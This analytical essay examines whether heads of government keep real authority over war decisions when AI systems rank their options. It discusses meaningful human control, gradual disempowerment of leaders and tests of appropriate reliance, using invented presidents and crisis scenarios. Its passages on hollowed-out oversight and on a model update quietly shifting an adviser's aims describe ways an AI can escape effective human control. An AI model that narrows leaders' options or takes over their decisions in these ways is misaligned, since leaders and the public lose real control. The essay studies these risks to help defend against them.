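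The best-known answer comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The paper builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that would respond to good reasons for acting differently. From this theory, the paper develops two conditions for human control of a system, meaning a machine together with the people and institutions around it.

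*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Suppose a hospital ship with 600 patients joins the Chinese line off Taiwan. A president would consider this an important reason against a plan that might lead to shooting. If the system counts the ship as just another vessel and still ranks escorts first, it has failed to track that reason.

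*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can answer for its outcomes. This person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a leader can approve every AI recommendation without meeting either one. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can meet both, even though pilots simply follow its instructions, because it serves their wish to avoid a crash and its engineers and regulators know its limits.

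Brandt's case might well pass the tracking test. If Brandt had told the staff before the crisis that avoiding war mattered more than getting food through quickly, and they had entered that priority into the system, its ranking of the options could have changed to match. The system would then be responding to Brandt's reasons, perhaps more faithfully than an admiral who favors escorts would.

Tracing is harder to establish. Brandt accepts responsibility for the order but doesn't know when the ranking is likely to be wrong. An engineer at the company that built the system knows how it fails, but doesn't know that Brandt is using it tonight and would not expect to be blamed for a war. Neither has both the understanding and the responsibility that tracing requires. Brandt could fix this by learning how the system performed in exercises with deadlines, which reports it cannot read and whether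 anyone has tested the current version. This doesn't require following the system's calculations, and an official could explain it in ten minutes if someone had done the tests.

Even then, Brandt might lack real authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a decision trace back to at least one suitable person, who could be the head of the defence ministry's AI office. That would be human control in their sense, but voters did not choose that person to make the decision. A head of government needs a stricter version, in which the decision traces back to the leader or to someone the leader can question before deciding. Tracking raises a similar difficulty, since the president, the navy and the software company may have different reasons, and someone has to decide whose reasons count.

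### The defence of narrow promises

Sullivan called human control over nuclear use "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He added that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI. There is a good case for the promise, though his remark can sound like an admission that it changed nothing.

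A leader can state the promise in one sentence, and any officer can tell what would break it. It would be impossible to write such a short rule for how well a president must understand an assessment, and rivals would be unlikely to let each other inspect the software behind it. The State Department's experience with "informing" suggests that broader promises are harder to retain in a text, though it does not prove that their breadth was the reason.

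A simple promise can also expand to cover more. Within two years, and under a different American president, the United States and China extended their promise of human control from the use of nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. Bessent's account is thin evidence of a norm, but a government that wanted to automate a nuclear threat would now have to contradict its own leader.

Most importantly, the promise of human control rules out the worst arrangement, in which a false alarm starts a nuclear war because nobody is in a position to reject it as Stanislav Petrov did. Suppose the responsible person would reject only one false alarm in five and defer to the machine on the rest. Requiring that person's approval would still prevent a fifth of the mistaken launches, provided the engineers did not grow careless because they expected a human to catch their errors. A person with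 very little real authority can therefore be worth keeping in the loop. Shanahan's complaint that the promise hides other dangers is a reason to add to the promise, which he regards as a beginning.

### What the Australian project would add

From 2022 to 2025, a project at the Australian National University studied AI and decisions to use force, with funding from Australia's defence department. Erskine collected its recommendations to the UN secretary-general in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. They deal with AI analysis much more than the official promises of human control do.

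Benjamin Zala of Monash University wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence as well as in launch orders. He includes the intelligence of allies without nuclear weapons, such as Australia, which hosts a ground station for American warning satellites. He would also limit the uses of AI-assisted warnings. One use he favours is working out how to move forces away from an incoming attack, where a mistake would do far less harm than a mistaken launch.

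The sociologist Jenny Davis proposes banning the automation of decisions to use force and including "experts-in-the-loop" among the main decision-makers. These experts would be senior officers and intelligence specialists with some technical training. Technicians alone would not be enough, because interpreting a warning about China requires knowledge of China. Her proposal would help a leader notice factual errors, but it would help less with choices between two defensible options, like those in Anthropic's trial.

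Toni Erskine, who led the project, wants leaders to learn that these systems' outputs are "data-driven guesses". She also wants governments to state explicitly that AI advice does not reduce leaders' responsibility. The West Point results raise doubts about how much education about AI helps. A statement about responsibility does not give anyone more control, though a minister who expects to be held responsible for a war may ask harder questions beforehand.

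The law professor Ashley Deeks makes the more practical suggestion that contracts should let a defence ministry see a system's training data, training process and known limits. Officials could then gain some of the understanding that tracing requires. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, who work on engineering at the university, suggest an independent regulator and agreed triggers for reassessing a system's risks. A new version of the model would be an obvious trigger, but Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models would leave little time for a reassessment.

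Neil Renic proposes looking for the points at which people can no longer exercise meaningful control. Researchers would put decision-makers through virtual-reality exercises, shorten the time available and observe when they stop reasoning about a recommendation or overriding it. If the exercises showed that a cabinet could question an AI assessment properly in two hours but not in twenty minutes, the government would know that it could not honestly promise human control over decisions due in twenty minutes. It could then look for ways to extend those deadlines, or decide in advance which actions it would refuse to take based only on an AI assessment.

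## The case that leaders stay in control and the case that control is emptied out

If a government learns that its cabinet needs two hours to question an AI assessment, it still has to act on that knowledge. Some researchers expect governments to make such corrections, as they have with earlier technologies. Others expect a *hollowing-out*, in which leaders gradually lose real authority while their formal authority stays unchanged. They argue that relying on AI also weakens a government's ability to correct itself. The optimists have mostly studied the civilian economy and the pessimists whole societies, so both arguments need some adapting before they apply to a head of government in a crisis.

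### The case for retained control

People who expect leaders to stay in control could accept this version of their argument:

1. Decisions on war turn on values and on how much risk to accept, which analysis cannot settle.
2. Leaders form their own views of an adversary and often discount what their agencies tell them.
3. Leaders can replace advisers, systems and suppliers that fail them.
4. Institutions adopt technology slowly where mistakes are costly, and build controls as they go.
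5. Better analysis strengthens a leader's judgement.

Leaders will therefore keep real authority over the decisions that matter most, even if software does most of the analysis.

History supports the claim about discounting. In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo studied British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union, and concluded that leaders rely on personal impressions. After meeting Mikhail Gorbachev several times, Reagan came to believe that Gorbachev wanted a different relationship, while American intelligence estimates still stressed Soviet military power. Carter's advisers Cyrus Vance and Zbigniew Brzezinski had much the same intelligence but disagreed about Soviet aims. Summits and phone calls still give leaders evidence that no software has filtered, though this evidence helps only with questions about people.

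The claim about slow adoption comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Productivity didn't rise much until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around electricity. They also distinguish having access to AI from using it in ways that change how an organisation works. By that standard, GenAI.mil's three million potential users are weak evidence of how much AI influences a president.

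They expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A system for predicting attacks could fail in the same way if it learned to treat the government's own military alerts as evidence of a coming attack.

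Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action works well. They think that usually either the reviewer approves actions without real scrutiny or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer controls that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic shutdowns and "least privilege", which gives a system only the access it needs. Least privilege would help in the Taiwan case. If the software that ranks the options has no access to the defence secretary's preference for naval escorts, that preference cannot affect the ranking.

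In later writing, they keep the theory but acknowledge its limits. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

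The original essay also excluded military AI, a gap that Kahn (2025) partly fills in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Kahn agrees that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier because the flight computer handles the launch better, yet the pilots remain responsible for the aircraft. Kahn thinks armed forces could manage over-reliance better than businesses do, since they can test systems thoroughly and impose doctrine and training on users. This is a good argument about officers, but it is weaker for presidents because nobody can order them to attend training.

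The philosopher Karina Vold defends the claim that AI strengthens judgement. In an article that Erskine and Miller summarise, she suggests that AI could help commanders picture a situation, compensate for fatigue, and limit and rank their options. A tired commander would surely benefit from some of this. But President Costa's shortened list left out the private offer to Beijing, so the same help can remove the best option even as it improves a leader's choice among the rest.

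### The case for hollowing-out

The opposing argument also starts from sensible behaviour:

1. It is reasonable for an official or a leader to rely on a system that does better than the people available.
2. Over time, this reliance weakens the means of checking the system, such as skilled staff, rival sources and the habit of asking questions.
3. Competitors at home and abroad punish anyone who holds back.
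4. No single step looks like a transfer of power, so nobody has an obvious occasion to resist.

Leaders will therefore lose real authority without anyone seizing it and without any change in the law.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could empty out human control of economies, cultures and states. They think states serve people tolerably well partly because citizens vote, but perhaps even more because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can object or refuse to cooperate. Rulers who live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and AI could put many more governments in that position. Politicians might still "ostensibly" make decisions while asking AI what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

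Similar reasoning applies inside a president's office. A president who needs hundreds of analysts, planners and diplomats to handle a blockade has to win their cooperation, and some of them will object that the plan is foolish. Replacing them with AI seems to increase the president's power, but it also removes the people who could check the software. Kulveit and colleagues count the apparent gain in power among AI's attractions for governments, since AI systems, if governments can control them, do not build rival power bases or challenge orders out of conviction.

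The philosopher John Danaher raised a related worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), that algocracy, or government by algorithm, would leave people unable to take part in public decisions or understand them. He compared it to rule by experts, which can lack legitimacy even when the experts are right. He doubted that resisting such systems or adapting to them would work without sacrificing other things people value. Danaher was concerned with citizens, but his argument extends to leaders, because voters who cannot follow the analysis depend on a president who can.

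Erskine and Miller group the problems of using AI in decisions about war under four "complications". AI may displace human judgement, so a country that fires a warning shot may face a system that does not recognise the signal. People may defer to AI and lose their own skills. Because AI is opaque, a state may be unable to explain to its citizens or to other countries why it went to war. AI may also change the institutions that use it, including how they learn from their mistakes.

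Opacity and institutional change matter especially because they affect whether a government can correct itself. John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion, and concluded that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options. Chilcot could reach that verdict because officials had left minutes, letters and intelligence papers, and he could question the people who wrote them. An inquiry into an AI-assisted war might have an even fuller record of what the system produced, but it would have much more trouble finding out why the system had, for example, rated peace talks so poorly.

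The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly, and each may build its own AI systems. Erskine and Miller fear that competing assessments would make a leader's task harder. But such assessments also give the optimists some support, because they could alert the leader to a weak estimate, as the range of figures on bin Laden did for Obama, provided that the systems do not all make the same errors.

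### The premise on which they part

Each side can accept most of what the other believes. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that war involves values, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that human approval can become a rubber stamp. They disagree over whether relying on AI weakens governments' ability to check its advice faster than they can rebuild that ability. If officials notice errors, train experts and retire bad systems in time, they can reverse each act of reliance. Otherwise, a leader may be free to replace an AI adviser but have nobody who can tell that it is bad and nothing to replace it with.

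Leaders' values only partly settle the dispute, because they protect a leader's control much less when a choice is close than when it is clear. Suppose a president will accept up to a 10% risk of war to get food to Taiwan. The president will send escort ships if the system estimates the risk of doing so at 8%, but not if it estimates 12%. The president's values are the same in both cases, so the difference between the estimates decides the outcome. A president whose limit was 1% or 40% would make the same choice on either estimate.

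The best evidence that institutions correct themselves comes from industries where failure is easy to see. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reputation for caution, pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. Crisis analysis is closer to social media, because a mistaken estimate, unlike a car crash, may never be noticed.

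Correction also requires a competent government. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They admit that resilience requires agencies to cooperate, find money and share warnings, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well.

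The pace of adoption is also in dispute. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. The military record so far supports Alexander on speed, since US forces were using Claude in a war about two years after defence agencies first adopted it.

Competition is the hardest problem for the optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have little reason to race towards unsafe AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. A president's crisis analysis is more like nuclear weapons in this respect, since part of its value lies in being better or faster than a rival's.

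Rivals could agree to limit their use of AI analysis, but each would want to check that the other was complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how much of a rival's briefing a language model wrote.

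The pessimists' case has a different weakness because it leaves out the people who fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people notice what a technology is doing, argue about it and organise. The demand for Trump's chatbot records and the mockery of Sweden's prime minister are small examples. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

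Jedlička is right that resistance means the hollowing-out of leaders' control is not inevitable. But the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, the biggest public conflict over military AI in 2026, led the Pentagon to use other models for the same work. People also need a visible target to resist, and a slight change of emphasis in a classified summary is hard to protest.

### Capable AI or misaligned AI

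AI needs only to be capable to hollow out a leader's control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI seeking power, and that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser who shares the leader's aims even speeds up the loss of control, because the leader has less reason to study the case.

A president loses little by relying on an AI system as long as it always proposes what a fully informed president would choose, but becomes more exposed to any change in the system. Suppose two presidents each have an AI adviser that works out 90% of cases. One president still works out 60% of cases personally, and the other only 20%. If the adviser's aims match theirs perfectly (α = 1), their payoffs are 0.96 and 0.92. If a new version of the model lowers α to 0.5, the payoffs fall to 0.78 and 0.56.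 The president who works out only 20% of cases loses twice as much and is also less likely to notice the change.

### When refusing advice is ruinous

Leaders can remain free to ignore advice even when ignoring it seriously harms them politically. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea, who had publicly pressed to extend the war to China. About two thirds of Americans disapproved, and Truman remained unpopular for the rest of his presidency. But he kept the war limited, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, defended his policy before the Senate.

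A president who overrules an AI system would need support from publicly respected people who reached their view without it. If no such people remain, the president can still reject the system's advice, but only by asking the country to trust one politician's hunch over the best analysis available. Few leaders would risk that, so the freedom to reject the advice would rarely affect what happens.

Optimists can fairly say that leaders should face consequences for ignoring good advice. Those consequences help hold leaders accountable if they depend on whether the refusal was sensible, but leaders who are penalized equally for every refusal only learn to agree.

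### Overriding on a whim

A president who rejects the system's advice on a whim still has real authority in the sense used so far. But a president who chooses without understanding the options has little control over the result.

A personal impression differs from a whim because it is based on evidence and can change with it. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler broke his word by occupying Prague, and Chamberlain changed his policy. Reagan trusted his impressions of Gorbachev in much the same way, and events largely bore him out. Yarhi-Milo's cases therefore support the claim that leaders think for themselves, but they do not show that leaders who discount their agencies choose well.

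### What each account predicts by the end of 2031

Both accounts predict that governments will use more AI, that a human will approve nearly every decision to go to war, and that some crises will end well, so these outcomes cannot show which account is right. Their predictions differ on several other outcomes.

| | If leaders stay in control | If control is emptied out |
|---|---|---|
| After a serious AI error | Governments restrict that use or bring people back into the work | Governments change the model or supplier and rely on AI as much as before |
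| Human analysts | Agencies pay for teams that can handle a crisis without AI | These teams shrink, even where agencies have promised to keep them |
| A change of leader | Crisis decisions change as much as they used to | Leaders with very different views make increasingly similar decisions |
| Countries that limit AI in crisis analysis | Some keep their limits through a crisis | Most drop them once a rival seems to gain an advantage |

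Similar decisions by different leaders would be weak evidence on their own that leaders had lost real authority, since good analysis might persuade all of them. The evidence would be stronger if the leaders disagreed about how much risk to take but still kept choosing whatever the system ranked first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. ForecastBench should soon seriously test this prediction. A clear and lasting AI lead over human teams would refute it, though a tie with superforecasters would not. Such a lead would also make it harder to believe that people can keep checking the analysis. Hollowing-out could happen without one, because governments might replace analysts with software that is only as good as they are but much cheaper.

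The difference between the two views may be easiest to observe in the response to errors, and the false report about the Chinese ship is an early example. If the optimists are right, the US military will limit who can turn a chatbot's answer into an intelligence report, and will keep that limit even when it becomes inconvenient in the next war.

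## Tests that tell retained authority from empty authority

The *override rate*, the share of an adviser's recommendations that the decision-maker rejects, is very weak evidence of whether a president advised by an AI system still controls crisis decisions. Anyone checking would probably start with it, and officials can calculate it from ordinary records.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and two leaders each reject ten.

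| | Leader A | Leader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 88 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Suppose two leaders each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. Leader A can tell good advice from bad. Leader B accepts 90% of the good advice and 90% of the bad, the same as if B rejected one recommendation in ten at random. If every question has only two possible answers, A makes 96 right decisions and B makes 82, fewer than the 90 B would have made by accepting everything.

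Real people can look a lot like B. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The participants seemed independent, overriding 30.5% of its recommendations, but they accepted 61% of its wrong advice and about 72% of its right advice. They made the right decision in only 64% of cases.

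### Right advice and wrong advice

A better test compares the share of right advice a leader accepts with the share of wrong advice the leader accepts. The gap is 78 percentage points for leader A, zero for leader B and about 11 for the car buyers.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using advice badly. Following the system too often or too seldom causes *reliance loss*, and following it in the wrong cases causes *discrimination loss*. By this measure, leader B's loss is entirely discrimination loss, because B rejects the ideal number of recommendations but the wrong ones. The framework also weights each mistake by how much worse it makes the outcome, so rejecting a plan slightly better than one's own counts for much less than rejecting one that would have prevented a war.

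Researchers call the goal *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. They found that two common measures fall short. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes sides. Two further measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, take account of who was right:

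- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches, among those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person holds firm, among those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose two ministers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions before and after seeing the AI's answers, and each initially disagrees with it on 30. The AI is right on 20 of those and the minister on 10. One minister switches on 12 of the 20 (60%) and holds firm on 7 of the 10 (70%). The other switches on 10 of the 20 and holds firm on 5 of the 10, which is no better than tossing a coin. Both end up agreeing with the AI on 85 questions and switch in half of their disagreements, so these simpler measures don't distinguish them.

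A government could run this test by planting errors in the assessments it uses in exercises, such as a ship that appears in two ports at once. Even five planted errors can expose an extreme case. Leader B, who accepts 90% of errors, has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching at least four of the five, while leader A has about a 74% chance. Smaller differences take far more planted errors to detect. Distinguishing a leader who catches half of all errors from one who catches 70% would take about 90 for each leader.

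The test's main weakness is that someone must know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments have used questions with fixed answers, and that 20 of the 22 relied on lay people. A president may be good at spotting impossible ship movements and still have no grounds for doubting an estimate of what China's leaders want.

### The effect of the lean

Measuring the effect of the system's lean does not require a right answer, so the test suits choices between defensible options, like those in Anthropic's trial. A defence ministry could give several crisis teams the same scenario and toss a coin for each team to decide which option the system favours. If eight teams in ten choose escorts when the system favours escorts, and three in ten choose escorts when it favours sanctions, the effect is 50 percentage points.

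With 20 teams, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 88 points. With 100 teams it would shrink to about 33 to 67, but few governments have that many. Each team could make several choices per exercise to provide more data, although those choices would not be fully independent. Leaders should agree beforehand that organisers may vary the advice, because a president who discovered a secret experiment might reasonably stop trusting the staff.

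A small effect can mislead, because it might come from a leader who ignores all advice or from a scenario in which one option is obviously better. A large effect might mean that the system's arguments persuaded the leader. To find out, organisers could have someone make an equally good case for the other option after the leader has chosen. A leader who then compares the two cases and can defend the choice has at least weighed the decision. If the leader simply sides with whoever spoke last, the choice depends on the order of the briefings.

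### The leader's first view

The president could also write down a preferred option and the main reasons for it before seeing the AI assessment. This takes a few minutes, and officials can later compare the note with the final decision. For numerical estimates, they can use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. If the president first puts the risk of war at 20%, the system's estimate is 60% and the president settles on 50%, the president has moved three quarters of the way to the system's figure.

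When the first view matches the AI's advice, officials cannot judge reliance from the note. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about experiments, where a person who agrees with an AI from the start may be relying on either the AI or their own judgement.

Holding firm is also easy to mistake for good judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. People kept their own answer in 80% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases when it was right and they were wrong. Much of their firmness was therefore a general reluctance to change their minds.

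Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI system answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In their comparison, this method beat giving people AI advice by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a tiebreaker in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and did worse when the AI was wrong. A president cannot hand the tiebreak on a war to someone else, but an intelligence agency could use the method to decide what a ship is carrying.

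A president's first view is independent only if AI has not already shaped it. A president who has read AI summaries all week may write down the option the system will later recommend, so the note recording that view should list what the president had read. A president who expects investigators to read the note may also write a safe answer instead of a candid one.

### What would change the assessment

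Adeyemi's advisers might predict that sanctions would overtake escorts in the system's ranking if China let food ships through for two days. An official can check by adding a report of this to the evidence and rerunning the system. If the advisers correctly predict eight of ten such changes, they understand a good deal about what drives the ranking. Similarly, Turner, a data analyst, wants to be able to explain how his conclusions might change if he made different choices before he puts his name to them.

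The leader can say how much an estimate would have to change to alter the decision. The answer matters most when the estimate is close to the highest risk the leader would accept.

Staff might learn to predict a system without knowing whether it is right. For example, they might know that it always favours sanctions when oil prices rise, but not whether it should. They might also ask the system what would change its ranking and repeat the answer, so someone has to rerun the system with the altered evidence.

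Extra information can make people trust advice more without making them better at judging it. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate AI assessments based on a car's photographs and on its technical details. These participants accepted more of the right advice (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% against 41.9%). They followed the system more when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the system was right. A minister who receives a well-sourced assessment could make the same mistake.

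### The list of options and the chance to refuse

To learn who wrote the list of options, officials need a record of who or what proposed each one, which ones were dropped, and why. They can test the list by having a second team draft options without AI. If that team proposes a private offer to Beijing that the system left out of President Costa's list, the president learns of the omission in time to consider the offer.

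The names on such a record may be unreliable. An official can take a plan from a chatbot and sign it, or add two weak options to make a preferred one look good. If the two teams produce similar lists, the analysis may be sound, or the people and the system may share an assumption.

A leader must also be able to refuse every option the system offers. Organisers of an exercise could reject the system's first choice six hours before the deadline and see whether officials can produce a workable alternative. This test builds on the withdrawal test, and adds that the leader must be able to bear the consequences of refusing. Before a crisis, a chief of staff could ask whether any respected commander or diplomat would publicly defend a president who overruled the system.

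Officials may rehearse for such a drill, and it carries no risk of voter backlash. A leader might also overestimate that backlash in a real crisis and never try to refuse, so a record without refusals does not prove that refusing was impossible.

### Three presidents tested

Presidents Adeyemi and Brandt have both followed the system's first choice for two years, so each has an override rate of zero. President Demir is a harder case. The results below are invented.

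| Test | Adeyemi | Brandt | Demir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Effect of the lean | 10 points | 85 points | 40 points |
| First view | Written down, with reasons | None | Written down, later changed |
| Changes in the ranking that staff predict | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Source of the options | Planners and software, working separately | Software | Software, plus one option from diplomats |
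| Refusal before the deadline | Second plan ready | No second plan | Second plan ready, but costly to choose |

Adeyemi clearly has real authority and Brandt clearly lacks it, although their decision records are identical. Demir wrote "sanctions" in the morning and ordered escorts in the evening. The system had estimated an 8% risk that escorts would lead to war, below Demir's limit of 10%, and nobody on the staff could check the estimate. Senior members of Demir's party had also praised the escort plan on television, so choosing the diplomats' plan would have started a fight within the party.

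Demir controlled the goal and the acceptable risk, but the system's risk estimate determined the choice. Demir could regain some control by asking the diplomats for their own estimate. If they put the risk at 15%, Demir would have to decide which estimate to believe, and would at least know that the decision depended on that judgment.

Averaging the six results into one score would be a mistake, because a president who catches every error but cannot get another plan by evening still has to accept the system's plan.

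### Published criteria

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, set out one of the fuller lists of criteria for human authority over AI output. They want a state to keep control even when it buys its models from private companies, and they warn that a person can be nominally in the loop while a supplier effectively determines the options. They ask for four properties:

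- *Contestability*: authorised staff can reject or override an output without disrupting the work.
- *Traceability*: staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped it.
- *Escalation*: unclear or high-stakes cases automatically go to a higher level of review.
- *Non-self-execution*: no output can directly trigger force or another grave action.

Brandt's government could meet all four. Its software might have a reject button, show the model's version and sources, send the blockade to the president and wait for a signature. Brandt still couldn't judge the ranking or get another plan. Escalation helps least at the top, since nobody ranks above the president. A president instead needs a case to go to people who can examine it independently.

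The criteria are practical, because a ministry can write them into a contract and inspect the system before a crisis. They would also make the tests easier to run, since staff cannot rerun an assessment if they do not know which version of the system produced it. Wei and Shu add a useful test of whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. But they report no experiments, and they are arguing for their own design, whose inner workings they keep secret.

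These criteria describe the system and its procedures, while the six tests mostly examine what people can do with them. The philosophers' conditions of tracking and tracing cover some of both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current guidance tells users to audit and double-check AI output, but that users have virtually none of the mechanisms they need to do this effectively.

### Few crises, secret records and artificial exercises

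Because real crises are rare, most of the evidence would have to come from exercises and smaller decisions, and much of it would concern the staff. This seriously limits the tests that count choices, but it matters less for the others, because even one failed attempt to produce a second plan is informative.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether leaders retain real authority. A government can still test itself, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance could inspect the results. The public could reasonably ask whether the government had run the tests, who graded them and which version of the system they covered, though a government that did badly would have a strong incentive to withhold even that.

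Exercises also differ from crises, since nobody dies and busy leaders often send deputies. Depending on the test, results may be better or worse than they would be in a crisis. Planners who cannot write a second plan in a calm exercise are unlikely to manage it in an emergency. But a president who misses planted errors in an exercise might read more carefully when a war is possible.

Repeated exercises would at least show how people change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials examined such changes. In their design, some people get the system at the start, some get it later, some lose it partway through and some never have it. Comparing long-time users with first-time users shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the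 system with people who never had it shows whether using it has weakened or improved their skills. The researchers also record the system's advice when they hide it from participants.

Crisis staffs could copy this design, ideally with whole teams. But the design depends on the system staying the same throughout, which is unlikely given the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.

### Justified deference and having no alternative

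The hardest objection is that a leader who rightly defers may behave exactly like one who cannot do otherwise. A president might study a missile-launch detector's excellent record and come to believe its reports. This president and Brandt would both accept everything their systems report. The lean would have a large effect on both, both would abandon a first view that the system contradicted, and neither could follow the calculations.

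Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), writing about humanity as a whole in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss of control, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For a national leader, the tests that can answer this objection are those that look for alternatives. The refusal test shows whether the leader could act differently in time, and a second team's list of options shows whether there is anything else to choose.

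Besides asking what would change the assessment, it also helps to ask what would change the leader's trust in the system. In an exercise, organisers could announce that the launch detector had failed half of its latest tests. A president who relied on the detector because of its record should then stop relying on it and turn to the trained crews. The West Point cadets similarly relied more on well-tested teammates.

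A small state's foreign minister might have good reason to trust a system and also have no alternative to it. Deferring to the system would then be reasonable, but the minister would have no real authority over that question. Brandt is in a worse position. If the same announcement were made about the system that ranks escorts and sanctions, Brandt would probably still follow its ranking, because nobody could produce another plan by evening.
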